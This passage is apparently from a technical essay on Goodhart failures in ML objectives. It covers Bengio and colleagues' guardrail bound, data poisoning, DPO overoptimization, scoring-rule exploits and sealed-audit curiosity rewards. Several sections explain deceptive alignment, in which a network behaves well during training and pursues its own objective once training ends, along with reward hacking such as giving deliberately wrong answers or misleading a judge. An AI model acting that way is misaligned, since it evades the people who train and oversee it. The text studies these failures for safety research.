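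Recording who said what would help with some planted text. Under the scheme that Bengio and colleagues propose, a planted review is evidence only that somebody wrote it, and the truth of its claim is one of several possible explanations. How much this helps depends on how well the predictor can identify the source. In the earlier example, a company's statement that its product is safe raised the probability from 60 to 64 percent. Twenty such statements from independent sources of the same reliability would raise it to 98 percent. If one person wrote all 20 under different names and the predictor could tell, they would count as one statement and the probability would stay at 64 percent.

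Bengio and colleagues concede that their scheme doesn't stop attacks that systematically shift the training data or target the program that labels the records. Their analysis assumes that nobody selected the data to make the posterior harmful. They think such selection would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident. If it did happen, further training would bring the predictor closer to a corrupted target.

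Reward models are open to the same attack, and optimization can amplify its effect. Suppose 49 percent of labelers prefer answer A to answer B, and a few dishonest labelers raise this to 51 percent. A model that predicts the labelers' choices raises its forecast for A by two percentage points. A policy that starts with equal probabilities for the two answers and is optimized against that model with a penalty of 0.01 would choose A 2 percent of the time without the dishonest labelers and 98 percent of the time with them.

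### A goal-directed process inside the predictor

Even with honest data, a predictor might contain an adversary that nobody put there. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue roughly as follows:

1. Training selects a network for its outputs and doesn't specify how the network computes them. On hard problems, an effective method may be an internal search for whatever best serves some objective.
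2. The internal objective can differ from the training objective, as long as the outputs score well during training.
3. Suppose the internal objective concerns events beyond the current update, and the network represents the fact that training would change it if it performed badly. Performing well then protects the objective.
4. If the network later detects that training has ended, performing well no longer serves this purpose, and the network may pursue its own objective instead.

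This is called deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned predictor could have exactly the same log-loss as an honest one, because the two differ only on questions that never appear in training.

Whether training would produce such a network is uncertain. One argument that it would is that many objectives would give a network a reason to predict well during training, while only a few would lead it to answer honestly everywhere. But a deceptive predictor must do everything an honest one does and also keep track of its own objective and situation, so gradient descent may favor networks without the extra machinery. Bengio and colleagues cite recent evidence that models can recognize when someone is evaluating them, and possibly when someone is training them, which makes it more plausible that a network could detect the end of training.

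Bengio and colleagues leave open the possibility that log-loss training produces an internal optimizer. They argue that, away from the optimum, the source of the errors doesn't matter, because an internal optimizer, ordinary approximation error and an undue belief in a hidden malicious agent could each cause serious harm only through the rare, coordinated pattern of errors described earlier.

Their design also gives the predictor no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over time. This helps less if the coordination is already in the parameters, because a fixed tendency to understate one type of danger doesn't require memory.

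### The bound on dangerous predictors

The formal version of this reply is the earlier bound C × R, or C_bad × R_shell in the paper's notation. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band at initialization, and C_bad limits how much training can multiply that fraction within a band. A predictor's risk is how much deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm H, compared with never answering. If the designers limit this risk to 0.69, for example, a predictor is dangerous when deploying it would more than double the odds of H.

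The proof takes one line. If D is the event that the predictor is dangerous, then at any step of training

P(D) = Σ P(D | band) × P(band) ≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ P(band) = C_bad × R_shell

because the probabilities of the bands sum to 1. The paper proves this inequality on the assumption that a finite C_bad exists and that training never reaches a set of predictors that had zero probability at the start. It doesn't prove that either factor is small, and it offers separate arguments for each.

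#### Are dangerous predictors rare to begin with?

The paper uses a mental health chatbot to illustrate the argument that R_shell is small. Suppose seriously harming 100 users would require the guardrail to approve 100 dangerous messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues say that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

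The argument for a small R_shell depends on how independent the errors are. If one predictor in a million has a single fault that makes it treat all such messages as harmless, the fraction is at least one in a million, no matter how many messages the harm requires. Such a shared cause seems quite likely, because a network computes all its answers from the same parameters.

The paper's geometric version of the argument shows how much this matters. Picture a predictor's errors as an arrow with d independent directions, where m of the directions are relevant to the harm. Predictors in the same band have arrows of similar length. If every direction is equally likely, the share of the squared length in the harmful directions averages m/d, and for any larger share v,

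P(share ≥ v) ≤ exp[−(d/2) × D(v, m/d)]

where D(v, u) = v log(v/u) + (1 − v) log[(1 − v)/(1 − u)].

Suppose 1 percent of the directions are relevant, and a predictor is dangerous if at least 5 percent of its squared error lies in them. D is then about 0.041. The bound is about 10^−9,000 with a million independent directions and 0.13 with 100. The bound therefore gives near certainty of safety or almost no assurance, depending on the number of independent directions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors can stop being rare if harmful errors line up with changes to the network that hardly affect the loss.

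R_shell also assumes that training starts from random parameters. The paper says the predictor should not start from an existing language model, but developers would have a strong financial reason to start from one anyway. If they did, the fraction of dangerous predictors could be much higher, because a network that has learned to imitate people may already have learned strategic behavior.

#### Does training make them more common?

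The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Training can still favor dangerous predictors by accident if danger correlates with something that affects the updates, such as gradient size. The paper predicts that this effect will grow with the number of errors the harm requires, not with the much larger number of questions the predictor can answer.

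This assumption is needed even when R_shell is tiny. If training made every predictor in some band dangerous, C_bad would have to be at least 1/R_shell, and the bound would be 1 or more, which rules nothing out. In the chatbot example, C_bad could be as large as 10^20,000 and still be finite.

Training often makes rare properties common. A random network with low loss would probably work differently from a trained network with equally low loss, because gradient descent favors some methods of computation over others. If internal search toward objectives is one of the favored methods, training could greatly increase the fraction of dangerous predictors within a band without ever rewarding harm. The bound was supposed to answer this step in the argument by Hubinger and colleagues, but the step is now an assumption about C_bad.

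Researchers could partly test the assumption. Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing predictors with similar loss and checking whether gradients or other quantities available to the optimizer can identify a stand-in for the dangerous group. If they can, C_bad may be large. If they can't, the result supports the assumption for that stand-in, but a different kind of danger might still correlate with the updates.

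#### Is the exact posterior safe?

The argument also depends on the exact posterior being safe behind the guardrail. The guardrail checks answers one at a time, but answers that are acceptable separately may be dangerous together. Suppose the probability of H is 0.1 percent if the system never answers, and each answer adds 0.01 to its log-odds. If these effects add up over 1,000 answers, the probability rises to about 96 percent. Bengio and colleagues say that developers have to check or assume that this doesn't happen. If it does, predictors very close to the posterior are probably dangerous too, so R_shell is close to 1 in the band with the lowest loss.

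The definition of risk also uses the posterior's probabilities instead of the true ones, so a predictor that exposes people to a hazard the data don't reveal may not count as dangerous.

### What each objective rewards

Suppose a judge approves honest answers to a difficult question 60 percent of the time and misleading answers 80 percent of the time. If approval earns 1 point, switching to the misleading answer raises a policy's expected reward by 0.2. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever answer earns more, so the policy can learn to mislead without a hidden goal or a plan to deceive.

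Under log-loss with honest data, a misleading forecast can only raise the expected loss. If the question never comes up in training, the forecast has no effect on the loss. A deceptive predictor would therefore have to arise as a side effect of learning to predict, whereas reward can directly train a policy to mislead its judge.

Developers who use a reward model have to find the misleading answers it scores too highly and correct those scores, and a more capable policy can find answers that the developers missed. Log-loss training gives a predictor no such incentive to mislead, but a low loss isn't enough to show that the predictor is honest. Developers also need evidence about its answers to questions that were rare or absent in training.

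## Mixed cases: whether the loss or the search makes the difference

Optimizing a reward differs from log-loss training in that it uses a different objective and searches over outputs. Cases that combine log-loss or another proper score with a search help separate the effects of these differences. If search alone caused Goodhart failures, they would occur when we search a well-fitted predictor for high-scoring outputs but not when we train under log-loss without such a search.

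### Searching a predictor for its most probable output

Machine translation models train under log-loss on pairs of sentences. To translate a new sentence, developers have usually looked for the mode, the output with the highest probability under the model. They can't check every candidate, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more outputs of 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe. Instead, they usually use beam search, which repeatedly extends a fixed number of partial translations by one token and keeps that same number of the most probable results.

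Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search that is guaranteed to find a model's most probable translation. Each added token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, so once the search has found one complete translation, it can drop every partial translation that is already less probable. They used this method to translate 2,169 English news sentences into German. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, and higher is better.

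| Search method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (always take the most probable next token) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search with 10 candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

A moderate search improved the translations slightly, but a perfect search, which always finds the most probable translation, made them much worse. The most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. In other translation models, it was empty for between 26 and 48 percent of sentences.

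Ruling out the shortest translations didn't stop the search from returning ones that were too short. When Stahlberg and Byrne required a translation to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many outputs were still only 30 to 50 percent of its length. Requiring exactly the length of the human translation worked better. On the half of the test set where they could run this search, it scored 37.9, against 37.0 for beam search. Probability therefore seems to be a decent guide to quality among translations of the right length.

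### The model or the decision rule

Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the models fail to represent whether a translation conveys the content of the source. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, replied that the problem is mostly the decision to output the most probable translation. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from models trained under log-loss. The lengths and word frequencies of these samples matched those of human translations reasonably well, while beam search produced translations that were usually too short. Empty translations were rare among the samples. Depending on the language pair, between 3 and 33 percent of sentences had any, and those sentences had about one in 1,000 draws.

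An output can be rare and still be the mode if the good outputs are numerous. Suppose a sentence has 1,000 good translations that share 99.5 percent of the probability equally, and the empty translation has the remaining 0.5 percent. Each good translation then has about 0.1 percent, so the empty one is five times as probable as any of them. Sampling from the model gives a good translation 199 times out of 200, but searching for the mode returns the empty translation.

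If human translators never leave a sentence blank, the 0.5 percent probability that the model gives to a blank translation is an error in the model, as Stahlberg and Byrne believed. But this error adds only 0.005 nats to the expected log-loss for the whole sentence, so training does little to remove it. When a sentence has more good translations, each gets a smaller share of the probability, so an even smaller error is enough to make the blank translation the most probable output.

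A model without any error can have the same problem, according to Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*. They imagine a dataset in which a fraction ε of the examples are noise, drawn from ten bad outputs, and the rest are drawn from N equally likely good ones. A bad output has probability ε/10 and a good one (1 − ε)/N, so a bad output is the mode when

ε / (1 − ε) > 10 / N

If a short sentence has 20 good translations, up to a third of the examples can be noise before the mode of a perfect predictor becomes worthless. The abstract of a scientific paper could be written in perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ good ways, which lowers the limit to about 8 × 10⁻³⁰, so even one bad example in a trillion would make the mode worthless.

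Their measurements fit this account. In a Chinese–English translation model, the probability of an empty output fell as the source sentence got longer, but the most probable output was empty more often. Evidently, the number of good translations grew faster than the probability of an empty one shrank.

Yoshida and colleagues also found the exact modes of three language models with 7 billion parameters for 1,000 instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7 percent of the instructions with LLaMA, a base model. It was empty for 16 percent with Alpaca and 7.7 percent with Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to answer users. Some of the other modes only repeated the prompt. When LLaMA's mode wasn't empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with one correct answer. These models are small by current standards, but the argument about perfect predictors doesn't depend on size.

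Search can also improve on sampling. In another of the paper's examples, a predictor learns from 100-word stories in which each word has a 10 percent chance of being misspelled. A sampled story has ten misspellings on average, and about one in 38,000 has none (the paper gives a much smaller probability, apparently by mistake). The most probable story has none, because the correct spelling of each word is more probable than any misspelling.

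### A better target for the search

Eikema and Aziz recommend an older rule, minimum Bayes risk decoding. It chooses the translation h with the highest expected utility under the model:

choice = the h that maximizes Σ p(y) × u(y, h)

where u(y, h) measures how well h would do if y were the correct translation. If u is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the sum is just the probability of h, and the rule selects the mode. Searching for the mode therefore makes sense if a translation is worthless unless it matches the reference word for word.

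Suppose instead that u measures similarity, that any two good translations in the example are 60 percent similar, and that an empty translation is not at all similar to them. A good translation then has an expected utility of about 0.6, while the empty one has 0.005.

Eikema and Aziz approximated this rule by drawing 30 samples per sentence and comparing each one with the others. On held-out sentences from the training domain, averaged over six translation directions, the approximation scored 30.2 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation. Beam search scored 29.4 and a single random sample 25.9. On a separate test of German and English news, beam search scored higher, 37.1 to 34.4. Later work by Bryan Eikema found that considering more candidates improves the approximation's results, whereas widening a beam search makes its translations worse.

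In these experiments, log-loss training produced roughly what a proper scoring rule should, a distribution that resembles the data. The failure came from using an output's probability as a proxy for its quality. This is extremal Goodhart, since Eikema and Aziz cite evidence that probability and quality rise together up to a point and then diverge. Unlike exploiting a reward model, which requires an output with a mistaken score, this failure can occur even when the probability of an empty translation is exactly right.

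The results support the view that search causes the failures, but they also show that the search target matters. The same models withstood a wider search when it targeted expected similarity instead of probability.

### Direct preference optimization

Preference training without a separate reward model is a harder case for the view that search is responsible. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a policy on human comparisons with nothing but a log-loss. The method, known as DPO, needs no reinforcement learning, and the policy writes no responses during training. It rests on a short derivation:

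1. Start from the earlier formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where π_ref is the starting policy and Z makes the probabilities for a given prompt sum to 1.
2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z.
3. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels.
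4. Putting this difference into the usual loss for reward models gives a loss for the policy itself:

loss = −log sigmoid(β log[π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)])

where y_w is the response that the labeler preferred and y_l is the other one. The policy now doubles as a reward model, in which a response's implicit reward is β times the logarithm of how much more probable it has become.

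In the rain and snow example, the expected loss is lowest when the policy's implied forecast that a labeler prefers "rain" is exactly 70 percent. With β at 0.1, the policy must again give odds of about 4,800 to 1 on writing "rain" to imply that forecast. Strict propriety holds, and the network is a perfectly calibrated predictor of labelers. But the guarantee covers only the forecast implied by the policy's probabilities. The probabilities themselves are as extreme as those that reinforcement learning would produce.

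### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether too much optimization also makes results worse in this kind of training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven values of β for each method. They measured how often GPT-4 rated a model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

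The win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the starting policy increased. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), also fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic in d did about equally well. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, and the largest deteriorated least.

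As in ordinary RLHF, penalizing length didn't remove the problem, and may have made it worse. Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting preferences was clearly related to the win rate. For text predictors, by contrast, a lower loss usually goes with better performance.

Rafailov and colleagues' explanation is that the loss leaves too much undetermined. In their simplest example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The dataset contains two comparisons, one in which A beat B and one in which B beat A, and C never appears. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B. The table compares this loss with ordinary log-loss on text that is half A and half B, for a starting policy that favors neither A nor B.

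| Probabilities of A, B and C | Preference loss | Log-loss on text |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| 1%, 1%, 98% | 0.69 | 4.61 |

A text predictor can't give C, a response nobody has judged, a high probability without lowering the probabilities of A and B, which log-loss penalizes heavily. The preference loss doesn't penalize this, so a policy that nearly always writes C gets the same preference loss as one that never writes it.

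Researchers have often observed that the probability of the preferred responses falls during DPO along with that of the rejected ones, so other responses must be gaining probability. Rafailov and colleagues found that a moderate fall was associated with better summaries, and a larger fall with worse ones. They also trained a small network on a single comparison in an artificial task with three choices at each step. All three training methods they tested moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

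A second weakness comes from limited data. Suppose 70 percent of labelers would prefer one response, but the dataset contains a single comparison, which that response won. The sample loss is then lowest for a forecast of 100 percent, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows, however large β is. The same sampling error makes a predictor overconfident after a few rainy days, but here it pushes the policy ever further from its starting point. IPO replaces the logarithm with a squared error that is lowest at a fixed gap. In these experiments, policies trained with IPO stayed closer to the starting policy, and the largest of them showed little or no decline.

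One could defend the view that search causes the failures by arguing that DPO contains an implicit search. Its derivation starts from the policy that a perfect optimizer would reach, so minimizing the loss gives the result of that search without carrying it out. This is a fair description of the rain and snow example.

It doesn't explain the three-response example as well. A separately trained reward model also has no data about C, but this gap does no harm until a policy is optimized against the reward model, and a KL penalty then keeps C rare unless the reward model happens to score it highly. In DPO, the policy and the reward model are one network, so any unjustified score for C immediately changes how often the policy produces it. The failure comes from the loss, which measures a ratio between the probabilities of responses instead of the probability of each.

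One remedy, also used for reward models, is to add comparisons of the policy's newest responses to the training data. Rafailov and colleagues cite several papers in which this was critical to better performance. The new comparisons would supply the missing evidence about C as soon as the policy began to write it.

### A proper score as part of the reward

Developers can also include a proper score in the reward. Suppose a model answers a question and states its confidence, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus a score for the stated confidence. This should discourage bluffing, because a confident wrong answer would get a bad score. Damani and colleagues trained language models with this kind of reward in 2025, using the Brier score.

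The choice of score matters a great deal. If an answer is correct with probability p and the model reports p honestly, the expected reward is

with the log score: p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

with the Brier score: p − p(1 − p) = p²

Both scores are strictly proper, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, so an honest report gets the best expected score for any given answer, but the model also chooses which answer to give.

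| Chance that the answer is correct | Reward with the log score | Reward with the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.225 | 0.01 |
| 30% | −0.311 | 0.09 |
| 50% | −0.193 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.089 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.575 | 0.81 |

Under the log score, a model whose best answer is right half the time has an expected reward of −0.193. It can get 0 instead by giving a clearly wrong answer, such as "banana" for the capital of a country, and reporting zero confidence, because the answer earns no credit and the forecast incurs no penalty. A deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the best answer's chance of being right is below about 65 percent. Under the Brier score, an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward.

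The propriety theorem doesn't prevent this, because the model controls the outcome as well as the forecast. Like the forecaster who published 83 percent, the model can lower the entropy term, here by choosing an event that is easy to predict.

Reducing the weight of the log score helps but doesn't remove the problem. At half weight, the break-even point falls to about 31 percent, and at a tenth it falls to about 0.01 percent. It stays above zero for any positive weight because the slope of the entropy goes to infinity as p approaches zero. The Brier score also creates an incentive to fail on purpose whenever it counts more than correctness does. If it counts double, for example, the expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative for any answer with less than an even chance of being correct.

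Even with the right weight, the reward depends on whoever decides what is correct. The judge in the earlier example approves honest answers to a difficult question 60 percent of the time and misleading ones 80 percent of the time. With the Brier score, if the model's stated confidence is perfectly calibrated to the judge's approval, the expected reward is 0.36 for the honest answer and 0.64 for the misleading one. The Brier score increases the advantage of misleading the judge from 0.20 to 0.28, because the judge's approval of the misleading answer is also easier to forecast.

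### Choosing which questions to forecast

Human forecasters face a similar incentive when they can pick their questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, study websites such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, where volunteers earn scores for predicting public events. They prove that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score should skip uncertain questions, even when she knows the true probability exactly.

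A question with a known probability q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), and higher scores are worse. A forecaster whose average is 0.09 can expect to raise it by answering any question with a probability between 10 and 90 percent. If she has answered nine questions and adds one with a probability of 30 percent, her expected average rises from 0.09 to about 0.10. Yet people who use the forecasts may need help most with uncertain questions.

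Some platforms instead score each forecaster relative to the others, but the average of these scores has a similar flaw. If the crowd already gives an event a 5 percent chance, a forecaster who is certain it won't happen can beat the crowd only slightly, so answering lowers their average if they usually beat the crowd by more.

Adding up relative scores instead of averaging them removes this incentive but creates one to copy the crowd's forecast on every available question. If three people forecast 20, 50 and 80 percent, their Brier scores average 0.31 whether or not the event happens, while the average forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25. Someone who knows nothing about the question therefore gains 0.06 by copying the average. Sempere and Lawsen point out that this copying makes the crowd's forecast slower to respond to news.

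In all these examples, the forecasters report honest probabilities under a strictly proper rule, and the distortion comes from their choice of questions. Log-loss training on a fixed dataset doesn't allow this choice, because the predictor has to give a probability for every token.

### Rewarding a measured reduction in log-loss

An agent can also be rewarded for improving a predictor, which researchers have long considered as a way to make artificial agents curious. An agent rewarded for large prediction errors may get stuck watching a television that shows random noise, because the noise never becomes predictable. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent instead for progress in predicting or compressing its experience.

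The agent here does search. It chooses what to learn next, and it will exploit any flaw in the measure of progress. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, a preprint from June, ask how far its total reward can exceed its true improvement. They assume a sealed audit, a fixed distribution of test cases that the agent can't choose, alter or inspect. If E_t is the predictor's expected log-loss on the audit after step t, the reward for that step is

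r_t = E_(t−1) − E_t

When these rewards are added up, every intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T = E_0 − E_T

If the loss goes from 2.0 to 1.5, back up to 1.8 and then down to 1.2, the rewards are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.6. They add up to 0.8, which is the improvement from start to finish. The total reward for any sequence of steps can't exceed the predictor's overall improvement.

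Random noise can't provide endless reward either. Suppose the predictor starts by giving heads a probability of 90 percent for a fair coin. Its expected loss is 1.20 per flip, and no predictor can get below the coin's entropy of 0.69, so the agent can receive at most 0.51 in total by reducing this loss. A reward for prediction error would continue to give the agent about 0.69 for every flip.

In practice, the audit is a finite set of test cases. Let Δ be the largest gap between measured and true loss for any predictor that the agent could reach. The measured rewards also cancel, so only the first and last measurements matter. Each can be off by at most Δ, which gives

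total measured reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ

For 1,000 predictors and 10,000 test cases, the finite-class bound discussed under regressional Goodhart gives a budget of about 0.21 nats, regardless of how many steps the agent takes.

Mittal and Gupta checked the cancellation argument with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. They also tested the reward on agents that divided their training among 24 kinds of grid puzzle and eight sources of pure noise. The agent rewarded for prediction error spent 50 percent of its training on noise, while the agent rewarded for progress on the audit spent 22 percent. The second agent also solved the puzzles more accurately (0.387 against 0.338). But dividing the training equally reached an accuracy of 0.376, so the practical gain was small.

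### How the guarantee fails

Each assumption in the argument is necessary, and Mittal and Gupta show what happens without it.

If the developers reward decreases in loss but count negative rewards as zero, an agent can earn reward by letting the loss rise from 1.2 to 1.5 nats and then bringing it back down. It earns 0.3 nats each time its predictor relearns what it had forgotten, so a hundred rounds earn 30 nats with no net improvement. In one experiment, the agent collected 1.42 nats this way while its predictor's loss rose by 0.07 nats.

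If the developers instead measure progress on data that the agent selects, the losses no longer cancel, because each step uses a different test. In the experiment, the total improvement was 29 to 30 nats on the agent's own data but about 0.73 nats on the sealed audit. When the agent's selection was most biased, the predictor got slightly worse on the audit.

The 2Δ bound is also useless if Δ is large, which happens when the predictor can memorize the test cases. Training directly on an audit of 24 cases made the predictor appear 2.39 nats better, but it was 1.50 nats worse on fresh cases.

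An agent can overfit to test cases without seeing them. In another experiment, an agent proposed 8,000 changes to a predictor and, after each one, saw only the resulting score on the same 200 cases. Measured progress exceeded true progress by 3.24 nats, about twice the finite-class bound of 1.64 nats for 8,000 predictors chosen in advance (with a 5 percent chance of failure). That bound doesn't apply here because the agent chose each change after seeing the earlier scores, so it could reach many more than 8,000 predictors.

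Simple precautions stopped this attack. Scoring each change on a fresh random subset of the cases reduced the excess to 1.37 nats. Rounding the scores, reporting only clear improvements, or releasing a single score at the end eliminated it. A larger audit also helped. The attack exceeded the limit in all 20 trials with audits of up to 800 cases and in none with 3,200 or more.

These results suggest that search alone is not enough to cause a Goodhart failure. However hard an agent searches for ways to lower the audit loss, the excess reward stays within a fixed limit if the agent can't choose the test or learn its contents. In contrast, the policy that trains against a reward model, the model that answers "banana" and the forecaster who skips hard questions all help to choose what gets scored. Mode search does too, since it picks an output and uses that output's own probability as the score.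 A loss can also fail by leaving some outputs unscored, as happens in DPO.

The sealed audit protects the measurement, but Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't show that the audit covers everything developers care about. Suppose the audit consists of ordinary text in which 30 percent of writers on some question repeat a misconception. A predictor that initially gives the misconception a probability of 5 percent has an expected loss of 0.93 nats on that question. Raising that probability to 30 percent lowers the loss to 0.61, so the agent makes 0.32 nats of genuine progress on the audit.
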